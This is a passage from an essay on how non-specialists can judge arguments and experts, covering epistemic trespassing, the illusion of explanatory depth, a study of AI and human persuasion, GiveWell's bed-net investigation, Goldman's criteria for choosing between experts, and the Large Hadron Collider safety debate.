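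He considers three such reasons and finds that trespassers can rarely rely on any of them. They may believe that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but outsiders can easily dismiss a field even though they would struggle to recognise a worthless one. They may believe that their own field's evidence settles the matter, but then they have to explain why the debate continues. Or they may believe that their skills transfer. Ballantyne describes a 1941 experiment in which Cincinnati schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. The experimenters explained to one group how water bends light. When they moved the target to a new depth, that group needed fewer shots to hit it than the boys who had heard no explanation. Skills can therefore transfer, but adjusting to a new depth is a much smaller step than moving from chemistry to medicine. Ballantyne reads the wider research as showing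 that transferring skills between fields is difficult, and that many people who fail at it believe they have succeeded.

Ballantyne's doubtful premise is that evidence from one field is seldom enough to settle a question that spans several. He allows that a mechanic with a reliable five-minute test for an engine fault can ignore a second test that takes hours. He thinks trespassers are different, because anyone who knows that a question spans several fields has reason to doubt that one of them is sufficient. But evidence from one field can nearly settle a question that involves four, and how often this happens is an empirical matter. The blogger Noah Smith, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, complains that Ballantyne relies on anecdote and conjecture, and asks who gets to draw the boundaries of expertise. *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a LessWrong post,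 objects to Ballantyne's view that he may ignore astrologers because their methods are unreliable. It argues that this is an outsider's judgement, and that people could use the same reasoning to dismiss religion or critical theory.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more permissive. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that trespassers must also know how and to whom to defer.

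Ballantyne sets laypeople aside, but his reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to them, since they lack the evidence of every field involved. His reasoning also poses a problem for Huemer's advice, because if a question spans four fields, a poll of the experts mostly surveys people who each know one part of it. Ballantyne does not object to people investigating questions outside their field, as long as they do not hold confident opinions about the answers. These people can also make conditional claims. For example, a palaeontologist could say that if geologists have dated an asteroid impact correctly, certain species died out too early for the impact to have killed them.

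### How well people understand mechanisms

People also overestimate how much they understand. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published a series of experiments on this in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, work. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation for each of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

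Participants rated their understanding lower after they wrote the explanations. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). This **illusion of explanatory depth** is therefore not just a general loss of confidence when people have to show what they know. Later researchers have found it in experts as well as novices.

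One possible cause, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts make it work. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* mentions another possible cause, that people feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

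This finding is a reason for caution, since object-level analysis consists largely of reasoning about mechanisms. But Rozenblit and Keil measured people's opinion of their own understanding, not their ability to spot a bad argument. Someone who cannot explain how a zipper works may still notice that another person's explanation contradicts itself. The experiment also suggests a remedy, because people discovered the gaps in their understanding when they tried to write an explanation. A reader who tries to write out the steps of an argument from memory is likely to find out how much of it they had recognised without understanding.

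### Persuasion and truth

Alexander's premise about convincing arguments came from his own reading. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, although it is a study of who persuades best. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. They then exchanged messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

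The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the ten positions they expected to argue most persuasively, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Most later came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Shift towards the position, compared with the control group |
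|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

All the persuaders argued for the same positions, yet the AI systems moved people nearly three times as far as the random laypeople did. The truth of the positions can't explain that difference, so how far a conversation moves someone depends heavily on who is arguing. A person who comes away impressed has learned a good deal about how persuasive the other party is, but perhaps very little about whether the claim is true.

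The AI systems wrote more than the debaters, averaging 294 words per message against 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held them to human length and speed, they made about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A defender of persuasion could argue that the AI systems simply gave people more evidence, but the accuracy of the claims seemed to matter little. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Even if every claim had been accurate, an advocate would still have chosen which ones to present.

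These results support Alexander's premise for a short conversation with a single advocate, but they do not establish it in general. Policy questions have no answer key, so Hackenburg and colleagues could not measure whether people ended up closer to the truth. Since everyone argued for the same ten positions, the results do not show whether the AI would have been equally persuasive for the opposite ones, as a likelihood ratio of 1 would require. The question about lying covered the whole conversation, and a participant could have doubted a particular claim without thinking the partner dishonest. The experiments also did not test how well people can judge arguments when they hear both sides and have a week to check them.

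When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Waiting therefore gives some protection against a persuasive conversation, but it may weaken the effect of good arguments just as much.

### What an outsider can check

Judging an argument can take much less skill than coming up with it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 times 97 is the answer. Technical disputes sometimes work this way, because each side has a motive to look for flaws in the other's case. Few laypeople would have found the gap in the cosmic-ray argument for the collider's safety, but once a physicist points it out, most readers can see why the argument needs another step and check whether the physicists supplied one. Readers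 may still need specialists to judge whether that step succeeds.

A reader can also check parts of an argument without being able to judge the whole. A commenter on Alexander's essay, celandine13, describes how she evaluates medical papers without being a biologist. She can see whether a study had 15 subjects or 15,000, and whether a claim needs five hypotheses to be true at once. (Five independent hypotheses that are each 80 per cent likely have only a 33 per cent chance of all being true.) She has caught arithmetic errors in popular books on fitness. When an odd claim would be interesting if true, she looks it up on Wikipedia and reads one scholarly paper, then reads more and asks experts if she is still unsure. Someone replied that they knew people with science doctorates who sounded just as sure of themselves and thought global warming was a hoax. The reply is fair, since a reader's confidence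 in their own checking is no evidence that it works. But other people can confirm an arithmetic error, no matter who found it.

Another commenter, Chris Hallquist, had followed the debate between evolutionists and creationists and found that it eventually became clear who was right. Alexander answered that this debate is unusual because evolution was overwhelmingly likely to begin with and a community that includes experts has written point-by-point rebuttals of creationist arguments. Historians rarely do this for pseudohistory. A layperson can therefore judge a dispute much more easily when specialists on each side have answered the other's points. The lack of a rebuttal may only mean that nobody competent thought it worth the time.

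Huemer's comparison also counts only true and false beliefs. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, objects that thinking critically has a different value, which he connects with forming and using a "critical identity". This may be a good reason to teach critical thinking, but it does not help someone who needs the right answer about a disputed drug. That person gains more from understanding what the experts' conclusion depends on. Someone who knows why experts endorse a treatment can notice when those reasons no longer hold, without waiting for the experts to change their minds.

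### An investigation of bed nets

In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity research organisation GiveWell, describes suspending trust in other people's judgement and studying a question until one can keep up with the experts on a narrow part of it. He calls this a **minimal-trust investigation**. One example is GiveWell's investigation of whether handing out long-lasting insecticide-treated nets is a cheap way to prevent malaria. The usual case for nets is that they block and kill mosquitoes, that they cost a few dollars, and that a review of randomised trials by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, found that they save 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

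Karnofsky began by reading the whole review and many of the trials behind it, some of them old and hard to find. He learned that the researchers had worked hard to make sure people used the nets, sometimes visiting daily or weekly, and charities do not do this. The most recent trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested long-lasting nets. The review's author thought no ethics committee would ever permit another trial. Any change since 2001 could therefore have weakened the case for nets, such as a change in how common malaria was, how manufacturers made the nets or how resistant mosquitoes were to the insecticide.

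GiveWell then looked for data on each of these changes and found that it was scattered. Many of the usage figures came from asking people whether they used their nets, which encourages them to give the answer they think the interviewer wants. Staff read manufacturers' product descriptions, watched nets being handed out, and visited homes, where many of the older nets had holes. They also asked charities for their records. The Against Malaria Foundation was the most responsive and sent photographs of people receiving and hanging nets, but at the time it had no figures on malaria cases before and after the nets were handed out.

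Some people told GiveWell that malaria had fallen wherever charities had distributed nets. GiveWell's investigators looked for the studies behind this claim and were not convinced. In at least one case, the malaria figures were estimates from a model that assumed there would be less malaria where there were more nets, so citing them as evidence that nets work was circular.

Karnofsky ended up close to the usual conclusion. He thought that people used their nets perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of the time, about as often as in the trials, and he was still worried about insecticide resistance. The work took at least dozens of hours and perhaps hundreds, spread over years. He says that this is one of the investigations he learned least from, and that most of GiveWell's others left far more doubt about the charitable programme being studied.

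The case supports both sides of the argument with Huemer. Someone who simply trusted the Cochrane review would have reached nearly the same answer in minutes, but would not have known that the evidence came from a different kind of net, or that resistant mosquitoes could undermine it even if no new trial were published. Karnofsky also had colleagues and a professional reason to spend the time, which most readers lack. He says he still takes 99 per cent of what he believes on trust.

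### From a sample to the rest

Since nobody can investigate everything in this way, Karnofsky uses the method mainly to decide whom to trust. He picks a small part of a subject, studies it closely, and looks for people who reason well about it. He then trusts them more on the parts he has not studied. He pays more attention to how thoughtful, open-minded and responsive they are than to whether they agree with him, because he may have misunderstood the part he studied.

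Smaller checks serve the same purpose. When one person criticises another for saying something, Karnofsky sometimes reads the original passage. This can take less than an hour, and he doesn't need to have a view about who is right. He has found misrepresentation so often that he no longer trusts such reports by default, even when they include a quotation.

A calculation shows how much a reader can learn from a few spot checks. Suppose 2 per cent of the factual claims in a careful author's books are wrong, compared with 20 per cent in a careless author's, and the reader thinks a new author is equally likely to be either. Before any checking, the chance that a given claim is wrong is 11 per cent. The reader then checks ten claims chosen at random from a long book.

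| Errors in ten claims | Chance that the author is careful | Chance that an unchecked claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 4% |
| One | 38% | 13% |
| Two | 5% | 19% |

A single error should hardly change the reader's trust in the rest of the book, but two errors make it almost certain that the author is careless. The calculation assumes that the checked claims resemble the unchecked ones, which is often false. Laypeople can most easily check quotations, dates and sums, and an author can get all of these right and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. A reader learns more by also checking some of the claims the conclusion depends on, even if each takes an afternoon and there is time for only two or three.

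## Can a non-specialist judge the experts?

A reader who has time to check two or three claims must take the rest on somebody's word, and on a contested question that means choosing between people who contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls this the novice/2-expert problem. His novice has no opinions about the subject that they would rely on, and has to decide before they could become an expert. Scientists can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, which the novice cannot do. But a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree did not see the crime either, and can still find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman looks for something similar in the case of experts, and considers five kinds of evidence:

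- how the experts perform when they argue with each other;
- how many other experts agree with each of them;
- how people who assess expertise rate them, including through degrees and academic posts;
- what interests and biases they have;
- how often they have been right before.

### Watching experts argue

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric, so a novice can seldom accept the conclusion on the strength of the argument itself. But they can still watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never answers hers, the best explanation may be that she knows more. Goldman treats quick and fluent replies as a much weaker sign of greater knowledge.

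Non-specialists can easily get this evidence whenever the dispute is public. For example, Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that shortly before the Large Hadron Collider was due to start, Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of Rainer Plaga's arguments about black holes. By Goldman's test this counts slightly against them, although they may have thought the remaining points too weak to need an answer.

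People can learn to look superior in a debate. Guerrero points out in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* that a good coach would train an expert to meet every objection with confidence, even when the expert has no answer. Coaching works especially well on an audience that cannot follow the content. Goldman recognizes the danger of polished witnesses, but Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that performance in debate deserves any substantial weight, because a quack may do as well as a real expert or better. A written exchange is safer than a live one because the novice has time to check whether each reply addresses the objection.

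### Ratings and credentials

Credentials are the easiest evidence to find. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy, 2024) discusses the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's proposal to rank people by their credentials, from a first degree through a doctorate and active research to major grants and awards. Anderson thinks "a simple Google search" is enough to place someone in this ranking.

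Checking credentials screens out people with no training, but long-running disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. Campaigners against climate science could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Credentials also reflect past work, and Grundmann gives the example of Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later denied that HIV causes AIDS. Citation counts favour survey articles and controversial papers, and a reviewer may accept a paper as important and well argued without believing its conclusion. Sometimes a whole profession's credentials mean little. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the mental health professions had many credentials but doubtful expertise.

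Goldman also observes that examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and beliefs the examiners consider basic. A credential is therefore partly a record of agreement with earlier experts. A novice who counts both an expert's doctorate and the expert's agreement with the field is partly counting the same evidence twice.

### When agreement adds weight

Goldman argues that whether a view deserves more trust when more experts hold it depends on how the additional experts came to hold it. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them.

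He proves this with Bayes' rule. Let X be the fact that one expert believes a claim H, and Y the fact that a second expert believes it too. The likelihood ratio for both together is

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

The first factor measures what the novice learns from the first expert, and the second measures what the second expert adds. A blind follower agrees with the first expert whether H is true or false, so both probabilities in the second factor are 1 and the factor has no effect. Someone who agrees with the first expert only 80 per cent of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the expert is right or wrong. The second opinion has value only if its holder would sometimes have caught the first expert's mistake.

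The earlier battery example shows how large the difference is. The chemist's endorsement had a likelihood ratio of 3 and raised the probability that the additive works from 20 to 43 per cent. Now a second chemist endorses the additive.

| How the second chemist reached the view | Likelihood ratio of the second endorsement | Probability that the additive works |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the first chemist | 1 | 43% |
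| Checked the first chemist's reasons, and would have rejected 40% of mistaken endorsements and 5% of correct ones | about 1.6 | 54% |
| Ran separate tests, with the same accuracy as the first chemist | 3 | 69% |

The middle row matters most in practice, because few scientists work completely alone or copy each other blindly. Goldman thinks a novice may often presume that scientists are at least partly independent, since they criticise each other's work. He rejects the philosopher John Pollock's stronger suggestion that people should assume independence until they have evidence against it. Even experts who have never influenced each other have often learned from the same third person.

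Coady (2007) replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people follow those who chose before them, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the majority of experts.

Followers can add weight to a guru's claim. Suppose a novice thinks a guru is equally likely to be a good source, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, who is right half the time. If a claim had even odds to begin with, the guru's word raises its probability to 70 per cent. A follower who never examines the claim, but who follows 80 per cent of good sources and 40 per cent of poor ones, raises it to 77 per cent. A second such follower, who chose the guru independently, raises it to 82 per cent. Each follower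 makes it more likely that the guru is a good source, and therefore that the claim is true. No number of followers can raise the probability above 90 per cent, because they all depend on the guru's judgement. Goldman's formula allows for this, since the novice should expect more followers when the guru is right. His conclusion that followers add nothing holds if they would have followed anyone, or if the novice already knows how good the guru is.

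### A hundred experts can be worth two

For numerical estimates, statisticians can say how much dependence costs. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, considered experts whose errors are correlated. In the simplest case, n experts estimate the same quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

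σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

The average of m fully independent experts would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts to which the group is equivalent:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

As the group grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. At a correlation of 0.1, going from 100 experts to 1,000 adds less than one independent opinion. Someone who wants a better answer should look for a person who uses different data or methods, even if that person is no more accurate than the others.

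The correlation ρ in the formula is between the experts' errors, not their opinions. Astronomers who predict the same eclipse agree because they are all right, so ρ cannot be estimated from agreement alone. In most disputes nobody has measured it, and a novice has to guess it from what the experts share, such as instruments, teachers, models or a single influential paper.

Goldman concludes that a count of experts can settle the matter when nearly all of them are on one side, but that a moderate majority proves little. As a rough illustration, 60 experts with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about two independent experts, and 40 with a correlation of 0.1 to about eight. He also says that scientific creationists would not persuade him even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders.

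### Experts with a stake in the answer

Information about experts' interests is often among the easiest for a novice to obtain, and it can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues, which found that 38 per cent of published studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Some of this gap may not be distortion, since companies may choose to fund studies of drugs they expect to do well. Even so, favourable conclusions are so predictable in company-funded studies that a reader learns little from one, while an unfavourable conclusion is surprising and deserves more attention.

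Guerrero describes a **strategic expertise context** as one in which an expert knows much more than the listener, both of them know this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. He thinks such situations are normal. For example, a doctor may want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was nobody's fault, and a scientist may want a grant. The listener has four questions to answer: whether the speaker is an expert, whether she is more expert than her rival, whether she is saying the truest thing she can, and whether this particular statement is likely to be accurate. Credentials help with the first two questions. They don't help the listener judge sincerity, and even a sincere expert can have an unconscious bias.

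Guerrero argues that testimony alone does not give people knowledge in these strategic situations. On a common view in philosophy, a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. A patient who believes an honest doctor would have believed a self-serving one just as readily, so the patient was lucky to have an honest one. How lucky depends on how many doctors are self-serving, and Guerrero acknowledges that nobody has good data on how common strategic situations are. His argument applies only to listeners who do nothing to check what they are told.

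Bias can be difficult to check for when the interested party is clever. Levy notes that the tobacco industry paid for research into real but very rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, so nobody had to falsify anything. A bias that a whole field shares is even harder to notice, because comparing one expert with another does not reveal it. Goldman mentions fields that may overstate the strength of their evidence when they compete with neighbouring fields for money.

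### How an expert's claim becomes checkable

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. But if novices cannot judge statements in the expert's field, it seems they cannot tell which of the expert's past statements were right.

His solution is that a statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Few people today could say whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. A novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that a person who repeatedly gets such answers right in advance must have some knowledge or method that others lack. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner does not know what will fix it but can tell when it is running again. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there were thousands of possible answers,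 as there were for the engineers who had to land a spacecraft on the moon.

The novice can use a few people who pass this test to identify many more experts. Proven experts have probably passed on their methods to the people they trained, and they can also say who else is competent.

The method only works where the answer becomes public and clear. Grundmann points out that history, mathematics and philosophy are not predictive in this sense, and that scientists test many predictions in laboratories where laypeople could not interpret the results. Even a mechanic's record is only partly visible because, as Levy says, a driver can tell whether the new brake pads work but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Larger questions can stay open for decades. Researchers have estimated that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000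 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but others have found that total mortality tends to fall in a recession. Levy asks how a novice could score economists' and epidemiologists' claims about Covid lockdowns when specialists cannot agree on the effects of the much earlier recession.

### Scoring a track record

The Brier score is a common way to grade an expert's probability forecasts once the outcomes are known. In the version Huang uses in *Track Records*, each forecast scores 1 minus the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives a coin a 30 per cent chance of landing heads scores 0.91 if it lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads.

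Luck heavily affects short forecasting records. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always gives heads a 60 per cent chance is worse than one who always says 70 per cent, but will still have the better score 23 per cent of the time after 20 tosses and about 12 per cent of the time after 100. Few experts on a contested technical question have made 20 comparable predictions.

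The choice of questions also distorts the score. Huang notes that a leading scientist who works only on very hard problems may have a worse record than a mediocre scientist, and that experts tend to publicise their controversial beliefs rather than their safe ones. Whoever compiles the record must also choose which statements to include. For example, people have argued over which of Yudkowsky's statements about AI count as predictions.

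Huang's main result is that listening to the people with the best records can make a community less accurate, even when everyone has perfect access to everyone's record. In her computer simulation, a community of scientists estimates how often a coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once per round and updates on the result, some more accurately than others. In one version they work alone. In the other, they also move towards the average view of the colleagues with the best records so far. Averaged over 600 runs of 100 rounds, the scientists who listened to the best performers ended up less accurate than those who worked alone. The colleagues they sought out most were also less likely to be the accurate ones.

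This happens because some scientists look excellent in the early rounds by chance, and their errors spread. Once everyone holds similar opinions, they make similar predictions, and it is no longer possible to tell good scientists from poor ones by their records. When Huang made the scientists wait 50 rounds before listening to each other, their accuracy improved greatly. Having half of them choose their sources at random helped much less.

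The simulation is very simple, and its scientists cannot learn to listen to fewer people. Huang reports that Bruner and Holman reached a more optimistic result with simulated scientists who can learn to do this and who build up trust slowly. A novice can still learn from the first simulation that a few early successes are weak evidence, and that the fame they bring may be even weaker evidence.

### Where experts can learn at all

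When an individual's record is missing, a novice can ask whether people in that line of work have any chance of becoming good at it. Daniel Kahneman had long studied the failures of expert judgement, while Gary Klein had studied people who make good decisions under pressure, such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback.

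An environment can be regular even when chance plays a large part in it. In poker, the odds are stable and a player soon sees the result of each hand, so skill can develop. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead face weak cues, late feedback or both. They may still feel as sure as a chess master does, which is why Kahneman and Klein say that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Kahneman and Klein also found that a professional can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking accounts and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

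A novice can often check these conditions without knowing the field, by asking how soon an expert finds out about a mistake. The mechanic learns quickly whether a repair worked, but never learns how long the old brake pads would have lasted. However, the conditions apply only to intuitive judgement. An astronomer can calculate an eclipse a century ahead without feedback on that eclipse, because the calculation relies on laws tested elsewhere. When an expert's conclusion combines calculation and judgement, the novice should ask about feedback on the judgement.

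### Levy's objection

Levy agrees that Goldman's criteria distinguish good experts from bad, and that people already use them. But he argues that novices can't use them well enough to tell whether they are trusting the right side, because that takes expertise they lack. In his view, a novice who tries is trespassing on a field outside their expertise, much as Linus Pauling did with vitamin C, but with less training than Pauling had.

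Climate change is his main example. Most novices can find out that climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet. Some who reject this view name experts who they say agree with them. Dissenters often accept that most experts disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink and say journals keep dissenting work out. To answer the charge of groupthink, a novice would need to know whether climate scientists depend on each other too much. Scientists in every field rely on colleagues' data and drop lines of research that others have abandoned, and how much of this is healthy varies by specialism.

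According to Levy, the other criteria don't help a novice either. Both sides have skilled debaters. Sceptics can have financial motives, but they reply that climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige. A scientist who overturned the consensus would also gain prestige, but Levy points out that gathering the evidence would take years of funding and the cooperation of many laboratories, which a dissenter might not get. Track records are disputed too, since some sceptics claim that scientists have manipulated the temperature data. Although Levy does not think the two sides are equally good, he thinks a novice who seriously wondered whom to trust could not establish the difference using these criteria.

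He argues that in practice people extend trust they already have. A *New York Times* reader and a Fox News viewer both see an expert introduced with a title and an institution, and both reasonably assume that a source they trust has chosen someone reliable. One of them ends up with better beliefs because they started with a better source. The criteria therefore help least when people have no idea whom to trust or already trust the wrong people, which is when they need the criteria most.

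The formula for correlated experts shows how much of this is right. Suppose 95 experts hold one view and 5 hold another. If the errors in both groups have a correlation of 0.1, the majority is equivalent to about nine independent experts and the minority to between three and four. When the correlation is the same on both sides, the larger group is always equivalent to more independent experts. Dissenters who allege "groupthink" therefore need the majority's errors to be more correlated than their own, and a novice can at least notice when they have given no reason to think so. But at a correlation of 0.5 the figures are nearly equal, at 2.0 and 1.7. As Levy claims, a novice who can't estimate the correlation can't say how strong the evidence from consensus is.

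His argument is weaker as a general verdict. He remarks that a dispute tends not to last when the record is clear enough for anyone to read. The disputes that last are therefore those in which the criteria have already failed, so they are a poor sample of the times people choose a surgeon or a builder. He also wants the criteria to show that one novice trusts well and another badly. Evidence that falls short of this can still be useful, unless one side has manufactured the signs that novices look for.

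Grundmann shares some of Levy's pessimism, since he finds most of the criteria of little use to laypeople and recognizes that counting experts requires knowing who the experts are. He proposes starting with science as an institution, which selects its members by training, open competition and criticism. A layperson can therefore accept those members as experts in a minimal sense and follow the view on which they agree. The layperson should stop if they discover that these standards have broken down, as they did in Soviet biology under Lysenko. This is sensible advice for anyone who already trusts science, but it does not help someone who doubts that science is trustworthy, so it seems to confirm Levy's point.

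Levy would rather change the novice's information environment than instruct the novice. When people began to buy from strangers whose reputations they did not know, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and laws on food quality. He wants equivalents for information that make reliable sources easier to recognize, but admits that governments or companies could abuse the power this would give them. Even if these measures eventually work, people who must choose an expert before then have only the imperfect criteria.

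### What a judge can use

Judges have to assess experts in fields outside their own as part of their job. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993, the governing test for scientific testimony in American courts was whether its underlying principle had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court then recommended four criteria, including general acceptance and peer review. To apply either of these two, the judge has to rely on other experts, which is little help if all of them have a connection to the case.

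Johnson argues that this would happen in a lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider. CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research, and the anthropologist Sharon Traweek describes particle physicists as a close community whose members know each other or want to. The collider was also built to discover some of the physics a judge would need. In Giddings and Mangano's analysis, a stable black hole would take billions of years to become dangerous if spacetime had nine or more dimensions, but perhaps only 300,000 years if it had five.

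Public statements about the risk did not help much either. In 2007 Jos Engelen, CERN's chief science officer, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees said the risk was at most one in 50 million, John Ellis of CERN contacted him. Ellis said he obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

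Johnson therefore advises judges not to depend on a calculated probability, and to assess in qualitative terms how far they can rely on the people who produced the assessment. He tells them to use evidence about:

- the organisation's culture;
- the norms of the scientific community;
- politics within the group;
- who has power over whom.

He also asks the judge to consider how complicated the safety argument is, rather than whether it is correct. Bias will not make anyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but it can affect a long argument, which gives its authors many chances to choose convenient assumptions and data. As a secondary strategy, a judge can compare what the experiment's supporters say in its defence with the opinions they express elsewhere.

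Johnson counts the reviewers' career interests and the complexity of the collider's safety case as reasons for scepticism, but some parts of the case are more complex than others. The cosmic-ray argument for charged black holes is short, and few of its steps require judgement. The argument from white dwarfs, which covers neutral black holes, is long and depends on disputable assumptions, so a judge who follows Johnson's advice should trust it less. A judge could also look at how well the organisation's reviews have worked on other problems. In 2007 a magnet for the collider exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces. Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed the mistake, so they provided much less assurance than four independent checks would have.

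Levy's objection applies here too, since it takes some knowledge of physics to tell an unhealthy culture from an ordinary one. But unlike most novices, a judge can question witnesses under oath and has experience of how people behave when their careers are at stake. A more serious limit is that this evidence can give a judge less reason to rely on CERN's assurance, but it can't show that a disaster is likely.

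Evidence of bias can also be ambiguous. In 2010 Ellis told a reporter that there was no scientific motivation for the safety reviews and that they were "a foregone conclusion". Johnson reads this as apparent confirmation that the researchers were not detached. Ellis said it was because every new worry comes back to the cosmic-ray argument, and someone with good reason to find that argument decisive would also call the reviews a foregone conclusion. On either reading, the reviewers would probably have called the collider safe whether or not it was, so by Goldman's reasoning their verdict adds almost nothing to the arguments they gave.

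## How often do arguments from mechanisms fail, and how should that change an estimate?

If reviewers would have given the same verdict whether or not a machine was safe, a reader can rely only on their argument. The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider uses the known behavior of particles, planets and stars to infer what a new machine will do. Some arguments of this kind have succeeded and others have failed, and some of the failures misled very able people who had made no error in any step they wrote down.

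### Kelvin's cooling Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted to know how long ago the Earth had solidified. Early nineteenth-century geologists largely treated its age as unlimited, but Kelvin thought the laws of thermodynamics ruled this out. He supposed that the Earth began equally hot throughout and that its surface had stayed cool ever since. As heat escapes by conduction, the cooled outer layer thickens and the temperature rises more gradually with depth. Kelvin could therefore use the rate of that rise to estimate how long the Earth had been cooling.

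For conduction in a uniform solid, the rate of rise near the surface is

G = T / √(πκt), so that t = T² / (πκG²).

Here T is how much hotter the rock was than the surface when cooling began, t is the time since then, and κ measures how fast heat spreads through rock. Kelvin took T to be 3,900°C, from experiments on melting rock, and G to be 36 degrees per kilometre, from measurements in several parts of the world. With κ at 1.2 square millimetres per second, these figures give an age of about 100 million years. Allowing for uncertainty in the measurements, Kelvin put the age between 24 million and 400 million years. He had also calculated that the energy released when the Sun's matter fell together could have kept it shining at its present rate for no more than 100 million years. He later lowered his figure for the Earth to about 20 million.

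The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, a 2007 article in American Scientist by Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, shows that Kelvin's answer would hardly have changed if he had included the heat from radioactivity inside the Earth. His mistake is usually explained by his not knowing about this heat. Radioactive decay produces heat at about half the rate at which the planet loses it, but the decay is spread through the mantle, a layer of rock 2,900 kilometres thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the top 100 kilometres, about 5 per cent of the mantle's volume. Kelvin's measurements do not explain the error either, since his calculation with the best modern values gives between 24 million and 96 million years.

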